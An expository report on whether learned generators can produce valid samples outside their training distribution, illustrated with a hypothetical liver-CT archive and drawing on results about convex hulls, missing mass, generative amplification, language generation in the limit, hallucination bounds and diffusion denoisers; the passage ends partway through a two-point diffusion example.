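# Can a Generative Model Produce Samples Outside Its Training Distribution?

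## What counts as a sample outside the training distribution

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples to produce new items resembling them, such as faces, paragraphs or CT scans. It is also called a learned generator, to distinguish it from a physically based simulator, which computes its output from stated equations and chosen parameter values. The examples come from a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible image or text. Nobody can write down that distribution for CT scans, so training adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its output follows a distribution close to it. To make a new item, the program draws random numbers, usually from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the network converts them into an image or a text.

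*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) surveys five main families of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image in one pass, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training updates the two in alternation, so the generator's images get harder to tell from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each example into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the example from the code. Feeding random codes to the decoder produces new samples. A normalizing flow turns random numbers into data through a chain of reversible transformations, so the exact probability density of any image under the model can be computed. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Each step uses an estimate of the score,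 the gradient of the log probability density, which points from a noisy image toward more probable ones nearby. The network learns to estimate the score by predicting known noise that has been added to the training examples. An autoregressive language model, the kind behind chatbots, computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment given everything before it, draws one, appends it and repeats.

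Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that a GAN's discriminator and a VAE's encoder are used only in training. New samples come from the fitted parameters, random numbers and, if the user gives one, a prompt. The random numbers carry no information about faces or livers, so apart from what a prompt contributes, anything both new and correct in a sample has to come from how the network generalizes from its training examples.

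### One hospital's scans

Suppose a hospital has collected 1,000 abdominal CT scans, each showing a liver tumor 5 to 20 mm across. Its radiologists overlook smaller tumors, and patients with larger ones go to a separate surgical center.

The population here is everyone with a liver tumor, anywhere. The training distribution is the one the hospital's scans came from, with its particular neighborhood, scanners and referral habits. The training set is the 1,000 scans themselves. The empirical distribution puts equal weight on each of those scans and none anywhere else:

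$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{x_i}, \qquad n = 1000,$$

where $\delta_{x_i}$ stands for a distribution that always returns scan $x_i$. Sampling from $\hat p$ amounts to pulling an old scan out of the archive at random.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. A 40 mm tumor is in the support of the population but outside the support of the training distribution. A 12 mm tumor in a patient seen next month is in both, even though it is not in the training set. In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between the two distributions with a selection variable $S$, which is 1 for cases included in the data and 0 for the rest. The data then follow $p(X \mid S=1)$, while people usually want the population distribution $p(X)$.

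Real collections can differ greatly from the population. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection, iCAD. A generator that matched the iCAD collection perfectly would hardly ever produce a benign mass. Biased collections are also found outside breast imaging. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review, found selection bias in 57% of the collections it assessed, and in 63% a bias that may keep results from applying at other clinics. A user may therefore want samples outside the training distribution, provided they bring the generator's output closer to the population.

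### New, valid and in proportion

Taken literally, the question whether a learned generator can produce samples outside its training distribution has a trivial answer. A program that sets every pixel at random does so, because the hospital's scanners never produce television static. The decoder of a textbook VAE adds a little Gaussian noise as its last step, and a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the model's support already contains every possible image, including static and scans of 30 mm tumors. These images are so improbable under the model, however, that in practice it would never generate them.

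The question is interesting only for samples that are new, valid and generated about as often as they should be. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, define novelty as the ability to produce samples that are not copies of the training data, and fidelity as the quality of the samples and how closely their distribution matches the true one. Pure noise has perfect novelty but zero fidelity, while a program that repeats its training data has high fidelity but no novelty. How a diffusion model achieves both needs explaining, because the model that best fits its training objective reproduces its training examples almost exactly.

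Fidelity depends on which distribution counts as the true one. For a standard collection of small photographs, such as the one Marion and Wu use in their experiments, it is the distribution the photographs came from. The hospital has to choose between its own intake and patients in general, because its generator could match the first and be badly wrong about the second.

Fidelity in this sense also combines realism with frequency, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, use the word more narrowly, for the realism of individual samples, and they test diversity and copying separately. One of their examples is a generator of cat pictures. The real pictures show mostly orange tabbies and calicos, with a few exotic caracals. The generator can produce all of these, but most of its output is caracals.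 Because its support is exactly right, it gets perfect scores on the usual versions of precision (the share of generated samples that fall within the real support) and recall (the share of real samples that fall within the generated one). But an estimate of how common caracals are, based on its output, would be far too high.

A theoretical result gives some idea of how much the frequency condition adds. Tewari describes a game devised by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which an adversary picks an infinite set from a known list of candidates and reveals its members one by one. After each reveal, the learner has to name a member that the adversary has not yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of candidate sets, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes. So in principle, a learner can produce samples that are both new and valid in a very general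 setting. But the game does not require the learner to cover the set or to produce its members at the correct rates. Its rules also guarantee that every member eventually appears among the examples, which is not guaranteed for any hospital archive.

### Six senses of "outside"

Even when validity and frequency are specified, people mean different things by a sample "outside" the data. The hospital's collection of tumors from 5 to 20 mm can illustrate six of these meanings.

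| Sense | What the generator should produce | What the 1,000 scans lack |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same distribution | A 12 mm tumor in a liver that belongs to none of the patients, though many scans are similar | Only this particular scan |
| Value between those seen (interpolation) | A 12 mm tumor, when the collection happens to have none between 11 and 13 mm | The diameter, with neighbors on both sides |
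| Unseen combination (composition) | An 18 mm tumor in the left lobe, when all large tumors are in the right lobe and all left-lobe tumors are small | The pairing |
| Value beyond the seen range (extrapolation) | A 30 mm tumor | Every diameter above 20 mm |
| Absent kind of case | A ruptured tumor bleeding into the abdomen, when no scan shows a rupture | The feature itself, in any form |
| Correct probability for a rare event | Tumors above 19 mm at the rate at which they occur, when two scans show one | Enough cases to pin down the rate |

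A new sample from the same distribution as the training data is outside the empirical distribution, which contains only the training examples, though it may not seem to be. A generator that cannot produce such samples can only reproduce its training data.

Whether interpolating to a 12 mm tumor goes outside the training distribution depends on why the 1,000 scans include no tumors between 11 and 13 mm. If the gap arose by chance, a 12 mm tumor is in the support of the distribution and just wasn't sampled. If a protocol sent patients with tumors in that range elsewhere, a 12 mm tumor is outside the support. The scans would look the same in both cases.

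For composition, Zhang and colleagues require at minimum that each ingredient appear in the data in some combination. A large tumor in the left lobe meets this condition because the data include both large tumors and left-lobe tumors. The population surely contains large left-lobe tumors, even if the archive does not. Rupture fails the condition because it never appears in the archive. When a value never appears in any form, the distribution of the matching scans is "completely unknown", so Zhang and colleagues conclude that generating such samples is impossible. This holds for a generator trained only on the hospital's scans. If its training data had included ruptures from another hospital, rupture would no longer be absent.

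A rare event is in the training data, but a generator can still produce it at the wrong rate. For example, it could produce flawless images of 19.5 mm tumors ten times too often, and you couldn't detect the error from any single image.

### The convex-hull argument

Geometry seems to offer a way to decide the matter without any talk of tumors. Write each image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, so that it becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixels. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all its weighted averages,

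$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of the training data is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around pins placed at the data points. On a common definition, a new point is interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, apply this definition literally. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, the probability that a new point lands in the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 as $d$ grows if $N$ is larger than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if it is smaller. At $d = 100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a 64 by 64 grayscale image has 4,096 dimensions. New points tend to fall outside the hull because most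 of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, over 99% of it lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalizing requires extrapolating even when the new points come from the same distribution as the old.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a standard image-recognition network to describe each picture by 512 numbers, then kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of them. For ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with a million training images, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull at 10 dimensions, 26% at 20 and 1% at 30. The difficulty remains even when only a few underlying variables govern the data. In a synthetic test with points along a one-dimensional curve, the number of examples needed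 for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve.

Under the hull definition, any generator that makes one new, ordinary scan has extrapolated, so the answer to this report's question would be trivially yes. I doubt that would satisfy anyone asking about 30 mm tumors.

The hull does not match the set of valid samples. Averaging two scans pixel by pixel, one with a tumor in the left lobe and one with a tumor in the right, produces a blurred liver with two half-strength tumors. That image is inside the hull, but no patient's scan looks like it. Next month's ordinary 12 mm scan, however, is almost certainly outside the hull.

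Hull membership also depends on the choice of coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and compressed the 128 activations in each network's last hidden layer to a few numbers. Four or eight numbers preserved the accuracy, and nearly all the test images then fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers about half did, which made it possible to compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of correct classification. Distance was the more reliable predictor. These were simple classifiers, so the result applies to generators only by analogy.

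The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes, and they ask for better geometric definitions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still cites their hull argument as motivation for methods that target points outside the support of the data. That step is weak because a new point can lie outside the hull of the training set and still be well within the support of the training distribution, as next month's ordinary scan does.

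The words "interpolation" and "extrapolation" work better for one named attribute at a time. For diameter alone, the hull is the interval from 5 to 20 mm, and a radiologist can measure whether a generated tumor has the size the user requested. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the words this way for drawings of circles in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Their training radii are whole numbers of pixels from 5 to 20, so a radius of 12.5 is interpolation and a radius of 25 is extrapolation.

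Each scan can be described by two numbers, the tumor's diameter and the amount of bleeding. Bleeding is zero in every training scan, so all 1,000 points lie on a line. A 30 mm tumor is further along that line, while a ruptured one is off it. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) calls generalizing off such a line hyperpolation and shows that it is sometimes possible. For example, a curved patch of lamplight on a wall is enough to suggest the whole cone of light in the room. Ord's examples work because the full shape is simpler than the observed slice of it. A thousand liver scans without a rupture seem unlikely to offer a similar clue.

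## What a data set can say about cases it does not contain

None of the hospital's 1,000 scans shows a ruptured tumor. Ruptures may not occur in the population at all, or they may be rare enough that these 1,000 patients happened not to include any. No learner, whatever its architecture, can tell which is true from the scans alone.

### Two populations, one data set

Call the population without ruptures $P_0$. Let $P_1$ be the same population, except that a small share $\varepsilon$ of the patients have a ruptured tumor:

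$$P_1 = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\, Q,$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of scans that show a rupture. Now draw $n$ patients at random from $P_1$. Each one lacks a rupture with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so all $n$ lack one with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When that happens, the scans follow exactly the same distribution as $n$ scans from $P_0$, and any method will give the same results on them as it would if ruptures didn't exist.

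At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ this probability is about 37%, because $(1-1/n)^n$ approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. So if one patient in 1,000 has a rupture, a random collection of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. A test that never reports ruptures in $P_0$ must miss them in at least about 37% of collections from $P_1$. More generally, the false-alarm rate in $P_0$ plus the miss rate in $P_1$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Any method with a lower total relies on an assumption from outside the data. Radiologists routinely rely on one, because they know from textbooks that liver tumors can rupture.

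The 37% figure applies to the favorable case, in which the hospital samples patients at random. If ambulances take every patient with a ruptured tumor to another hospital, the archive will contain no ruptured tumors, however large it grows.

### Putting a number on "never seen"

Seeing no ruptures does limit how common they can be. Suppose the true rate is $p$. A sample of $n$ patients then contains no case with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

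$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the rate of an event that occurred zero times in $n$ trials. For the hospital's 1,000 scans, the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000 and the lower bound is still zero.

The bound can be loose. Take a condition that affects 1 patient in 50,000 and a random collection of 10,000 patients. The chance that the collection has no case at all is

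$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

If a condition affects 1 in 50,000 people, about 82% of random data sets of 10,000 patients will contain no case of it. With no case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, fifteen times the true rate. The other 18% contain at least one case, which makes the condition look at least five times too common. So a generator that copied the frequencies in its data perfectly would either leave the condition out or produce it at least five times too often. A data set needs about 150,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case. In a cohort of 300, the chance of having none is 99.4%.

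The rule of three applies to one condition that somebody has thought to ask about. An archive lacks many conditions, and there may be no list of them. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define the missing mass as the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample. Alan Turing developed a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

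$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample.

The estimate works because a patient removed from the collection is in almost the same position as the next patient to arrive. The removed patient's diagnosis is missing from the remaining records exactly when it appears once in the full collection. If each patient is removed in turn, the share with a diagnosis not found among the others is therefore $N_1/n$, and the chance that the next patient has a new diagnosis is about the same. If diagnosis $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected missing mass is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$ and the expected value of the estimate is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. If 120 diagnoses appear once among 10,000 patients, about 1.2% of future patients will have a diagnosis that the archive lacks. The estimate does not identify those diagnoses.

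The Good-Turing estimate is also too coarse for very rare cases. McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000 that it is usually within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the missing mass, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 patients that is about one percentage point, which is fine if the missing mass is 10% but useless if it is 1 in 50,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass for every distribution. Good-Turing does so when probabilities fall off slowly, roughly as a power law, but not when they fall off geometrically. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof and shows that in the power-law case no other estimator converges much faster. So anyone estimating very rare events has to assume something about how quickly probabilities shrink. For measurements such as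 tumor diameter, extreme value theory provides such an assumption.

### Why generating more samples adds no information

Suppose the hospital trains a generator on its 1,000 scans and produces a million new ones. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the population, $D$ for the training data and $G$ for the generated scans. The data depend on $\theta$. The generated scans depend only on the data and on random numbers that have nothing to do with $\theta$. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

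$$I(\theta; G) \le I(\theta; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No amount of generating can make $G$ more informative about the population than $D$ was. If the developers first trained the network on another hospital's scans, those belong in $D$ as well.

The inequality compares two people with the same background knowledge, one of whom studies the data and the other the generated samples. But if the generator's designers knew something about the population and built it into the model, someone who lacks that knowledge can learn more from the generated samples than from the raw data.

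*Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) describes a simple case in which the model adds no useful information to its training data. The model is fitted to 100 events from a distribution whose true mean is 0. The mean of 100 real events is typically off by about 0.1. Drawing more real events would shrink that error, but drawing more from the fitted model only brings the mean closer to that of the 100 training events, so the error stays at about 0.1.

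### A generator that beats its training data

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider need huge numbers of simulated collisions, called events, and simulating them from theory takes a lot of computation. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) examines how many useful events a generator that needs less computation can add. Its result looks like a counterexample to the inequality.

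Their simplest test uses a distribution with two humps, an equal mixture of two Gaussians of width 1 centered at −4 and 4. They drew 100 points from it, trained a GAN on them and had it generate thousands more. To score the result, they divided the line into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal true probability and measured how far the share of points in each interval was from the correct share.

The error fell as the GAN generated more points, and it leveled off between 1,000 and 10,000 points. The 10,000 generated points described the curve about as well as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of intervals. The amplification factor is this equivalent number of real points divided by the number of training points, and it was above five with 50 intervals. Butter and colleagues trained the GAN 100 times to measure the spread, so the gain doesn't come from one lucky run.

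The network can describe the population better than the histogram does only because the true curve is smooth. With 100 points in 50 intervals, each interval holds two points on average, but by chance it could easily hold none or four. A histogram keeps these chance errors because it treats each interval separately. A network trained with added noise and other safeguards against overfitting tends to produce a curve without 50 separate jumps, so neighboring intervals effectively share their data and some of the errors cancel. If the population had a narrow spike between the humps, the same smoothing would flatten it.

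A benchmark in the same paper supports this reading. Butter and colleagues also fitted a formula to the 100 points, assuming that the curve was a sum of two Gaussians, which left only five numbers to estimate. The fit was as accurate as about 300, 500 and nearly 1,000 real points at 10, 20 and 50 intervals, somewhat better than the GAN. It used the same data as the GAN but made a stronger assumption, which happened to be correct. These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, because anyone willing to assume smoothness could have got a similar gain from the 100 points without generating anything.

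The gain also depends on the property being estimated. *Calomplification* (2022) describes a generator trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers, the cascades that a particle sets off in a detector. The paper reports a gain of more than a factor of 50 for detailed correlations between measurements, but none for coarse properties such as an overall mean.

### How much amplification to expect

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) state in *Forecasting Generative Amplification* that, from a purely frequentist viewpoint, amplification is impossible without additional assumptions. They also work through a one-parameter example in which the population is a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1, and the model is a Gaussian of the same width whose mean is the average of 1,000 training points.

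Suppose you want the probability $I$ of a value between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.19. Counting the training points in that interval gives a typical error of about 0.012. The fitted mean is off by about 0.03, but sliding the whole curve that far changes the interval's probability by only 0.0015. To get an error that small by counting, you would need about 70 times as many real points:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{I(1-I)}{(dI/d\mu)^2} \approx \frac{0.154}{0.0022} \approx 70.$$

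The same formula gives about 69 for values above 3, although 1,000 training points contain only one or two such values. That number depends on the assumption that the tail is Gaussian, which one or two points can hardly test.

Neural networks make weaker assumptions, and their results vary much more:

| Study and generator | What the test measured | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Butter and colleagues: GAN, 100 points on the two-humped curve | Probability in 50 intervals | Above 5 |
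| Butter and colleagues: GAN, 500 points on a five-dimensional shell | Probability in 243 regions | Nearly 4 |
| Bahl and colleagues: transformer, points on a two-dimensional ring | Probability of one inner band holding 5% of the points | 2.6 |
| Bahl and colleagues: the same ring | Probability of the outermost 5% | Below 1 |
| Bahl and colleagues: best networks, about 500,000 collisions producing top quarks | All features of each collision together | About 0.1 |
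| Bahl and colleagues: best networks, about 200,000 top-quark collisions with four extra jets | Share of collisions in one sparse mass range | About 10 |

A factor of 0.1 means that a generator trained on 500,000 collisions described collisions as well as 50,000 real ones would. A collision has many correlated features, and the network gets some of the correlations wrong, which hurts more than smoothing helps. In the sparse mass range, the test measures only the share of collisions that fall there. The training set has just a few dozen of them, so counting is very noisy and smoothing helps a lot. Smoothing can't be expected to help this much in every tail, because in the ring's tail the generator did worse than its own training data. In four dimensions, its factor in the outermost 5% was close to zero.

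Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026), in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, found much larger gains by giving the network less to learn. Their network learns one function from physical theory, which sets how likely each arrangement of outgoing particles is, and conventional code handles everything else. The simplest process they studied produces a Z boson and one gluon. Of the million training events, three had a Z boson with sideways momentum between 700 and 800 GeV. The trained network estimated the share of events in that window as accurately as 60,000 real events would. On a stricter test that also compares the distribution inside the window, it was equivalent to 8,000 real events. Networks trained on 10,000 or 100,000 events had no examples in the window but still predicted the rate there well.

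The network did succeed beyond the observed range, for several reasons. The function is smooth, and theory guarantees that it has no structure finer than the mass peaks of known particles, whereas no comparable guarantee exists for liver scans. The network has the symmetries of special relativity built in. Each training example also gives the exact value of the function at that point, while an ordinary generator is trained only on random draws.

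### Valid output without knowing the target

In both of the earlier populations, with and without ruptures, a generator that never produces a rupture makes only valid scans, though its output would be missing the ruptures that occur in one of them. It therefore doesn't need information about which population it was trained on.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) generalize this to a theorem in *Language Generation in the Limit*. In their game, an adversary reveals a hidden set of strings, called the target language, and a learner has to produce new members of it without being told whether its outputs are correct.

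In an older version of the game, the learner has to name the target. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most interesting lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use an example to illustrate the difference between naming the target and producing new members of it. The candidates are all sequences of whole numbers that go up in equal steps, either from a starting point or forever in both directions. Once the learner has seen 4 and 10, it can safely output 16, 22, 28 and so on, because every candidate that contains 4 and 10 contains those too.

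Naming the sequence is much harder. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from 0 up", which it must eventually do in case that is the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and repeats this forever. The target turns out to be all the integers, so the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

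For more complicated lists, generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If a candidate listed before the target contains the whole target plus some extra strings, every example fits it, so the learner never moves past it and may keep producing the extra strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan fix the problem by restricting which candidates the learner may use. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. The proof then takes three steps:

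1. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so. Only finitely many candidates come before it. Each of those that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string in it, and the adversary eventually reveals that string and eliminates the candidate. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the target.
2. Critical candidates are nested. If two are critical at the same time, the later one on the list is a subset of the earlier one.
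3. At step $t$ the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates, picks the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. Once the target is critical and among those $t$ candidates, the learner's pick is the target or a subset of it, so the output is valid.

The learner never finds out when it has reached that point. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the time this takes can depend on the target and the order of the examples. But if the list of candidate languages is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough.

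This is consistent with the two-population argument because the learner relies on the assumption that the list it has from the start contains the target. For liver scans, someone would have to list possible sets of valid scans and be sure that the right one was included.

### What validity costs in breadth

The learner can never verify that its current candidate is small enough, so it keeps moving to smaller ones, and its output may shrink to a tiny part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better method could avoid this.

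Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that full breadth is impossible for most lists. They replace the adversary with random samples and require that the generator eventually be able to output every unseen string in the target and nothing else. If no learner can identify the target for a given list, then no generator from a broad class can meet this requirement. The class includes every model that writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so it covers today's language models. Roughly, if such a generator existed, a learner could identify the target by comparing the candidates on the list with what the generator is able to produce, which contradicts the assumption. The result holds even if the generator may omit finitely many strings, provided the set of strings it can output eventually stops changing.

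Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that full breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list if the learner sees examples of invalid strings as well as valid ones. For a hospital, the invalid examples could be generated scans that a radiologist has marked as anatomically impossible.

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) relax the requirement of full coverage. They list the target's strings in order and measure what fraction of the first $N$ the generator ever produces, as $N$ grows. The original algorithm's fraction can fall to zero, but theirs always stays above a fixed positive constant. The best possible guarantee is one half. Even a learner that knew the target couldn't guarantee more, because it takes turns with the adversary, which can claim half the strings first.

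An average coverage of one half can still leave large gaps, such as a whole topic on which the generator produces nothing. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore studies coverage within every large region. For some lists, any generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. In November 2026, Kleinberg and Wei, in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, determined the exact best local guarantee for strings arranged along a line. It can be any value from zero to one half, depending on the list. When the strings are points in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations inside language models, there may be no single best generator, because better coverage of one possible target can mean worse coverage of another.

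Tolerating errors doesn't always make a generator broader. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for which no rate of invalid output, however high, increases its breadth.

### Facts that appear only once

Those results cover which strings a generator can produce, but not how often it produces them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) account for frequency in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and assume ideal training data with no false statements. They also assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text about that often.

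Such a model can't simply repeat the statements in its training data, because it would then produce them more often than they occur in the world. It has to leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen, and the Good-Turing estimate gives the amount, which is about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. But the data don't reveal which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones than true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over the training data,

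$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{N_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof also assumes that no unseen statement is far more likely than the average one. If half of all lunch reports appear only once in the training text, about half of the lunch reports that a calibrated model generates will be false. The bound is weak for article titles, because each title usually appears in many places, and it does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. When models invent references, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

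*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's formula gives an error rate of at least 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

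But hallucination isn't inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error, though it wouldn't be calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after later training, which reduced its hallucinations, among other things.

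An image generator usually cannot output "I don't know". If 1.2% of future patients will have diagnoses that the archive lacks, the generator can leave them out and get the frequencies wrong, or fill that 1.2% with scans of conditions it has never seen. The proofs cover facts with no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, so they apply only partly to scans. An unseen diagnosis may resemble ones in the archive, which would make it easier to guess.

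## How a trained generator makes samples that are not copies

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly on the hospital's 1,000 scans would return only those scans, so it would never produce one showing an unseen diagnosis. Real diffusion models mostly produce new images, and what is new in them comes from the ways the trained network falls short of that objective.

### From a scan to noise and back

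Training starts by damaging a scan. Write the scan as a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values and add noise to it:

$$z = x + s\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise level $s$ sets their strength. At a small $s$ the scan looks grainy, and at a large one it disappears into static. The network acts as a denoiser $D$. It takes in the noisy image and the noise level, and outputs an estimate of the clean scan. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the denoising loss, which is the average squared error of that estimate over the $n$ training scans and the random noise:

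$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\big\| D(x_i + s\varepsilon,\, s) - x_i \big\|^2,$$

averaged again over many noise levels. Many models estimate the noise instead of the clean scan, but that amounts to the same thing, because $\varepsilon = (z - x)/s$.

The denoiser also gives the score. At noise level $s$, the score is $(D(z,s) - z)/s^2$, a vector that points from the noisy image $z$ toward the estimated clean image $D(z,s)$.

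To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at a large $s$ and lowers the noise level in small steps. In a common version without extra randomness, a step from $s$ to a lower level $s'$ is

$$z' = D(z,s) + \frac{s'}{s}\,\big(z - D(z,s)\big).$$

Lowering the noise level by 10% moves the image 10% of the way toward the current estimate of the clean image. The sampler then computes a new estimate and repeats until no noise remains.

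Which function $D$ makes the loss as small as possible? Fix one noisy image $z$. Any of the training scans could have produced it, but a nearby scan is a likelier origin than a distant one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the training scans, weighted by how likely each one is to be the origin:

$$D^*(z,s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(z)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(z) = \frac{e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/2s^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-x_j\|^2/2s^2}}.$$

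At high noise, the ideal denoiser weights all the training images nearly equally, so its output is close to their average. At low noise, it gives practically all the weight to the nearest one. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show how abruptly the weights can shift from one training image to another in high dimensions. If a noisy 64 by 64 pixel image has squared distances of $4{,}096\,s^2$ and $4{,}116\,s^2$ to two training images, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the distances differ by about a quarter of a percent, but the nearer image gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight.

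A sampler that uses $D^*$ ends up at a training scan. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains this as a feedback loop. The closer the image gets to one scan, the more weight that scan receives, and the more strongly the next step pulls the image toward it. The result also follows exactly from how the ideal denoiser works. Sampling with it reverses the noising process, which started from the empirical distribution of training scans, so sampling ends there.

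*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the correct denoiser for the whole population has a higher training loss than $D^*$. So even if a sufficiently flexible network had learned the population's denoiser, further training on the same scans would lead it away from that denoiser and toward copying. The paper also proves that, for data in well-separated clusters, the gap in training loss grows as the noise level falls.

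### Two training points

The smallest interesting data set has two numbers in it, −1 and +1. The factor $e^{-(z^2+1)/2s^2}$ appears in every term of the formula and cancels, which leaves

$$D^*(z,s) = \frac{e^{z/s^2} - e^{-z/s^2}}{e^{z/s^2} + e^{-z/s^2}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{s^2}\right).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 in the middle. As the noise level falls, the curve turns into a cliff:

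| Noise level $s$ | Ideal estimate at $z = 0.1$ | Slope of the curve at $z = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 100 |

A sampling path that starts above zero stays above zero and ends at +1, and one that starts below zero ends at −1, so no path ends in between.

Now suppose the network cannot learn a curve with a slope above 1. Below noise level 1, the best it can learn is roughly a straight ramp, with $D(z) = z$ between −1 and +1 and a flat line on either side. For any $z$ on the ramp, the estimate of the clean number equals the noisy number, so the sampler leaves $z$ where it is. At noise level 1, about 48% of the paths are between −1 and +1, and all of them stay where they are and become new points. The other 52% end at −1 or +1.

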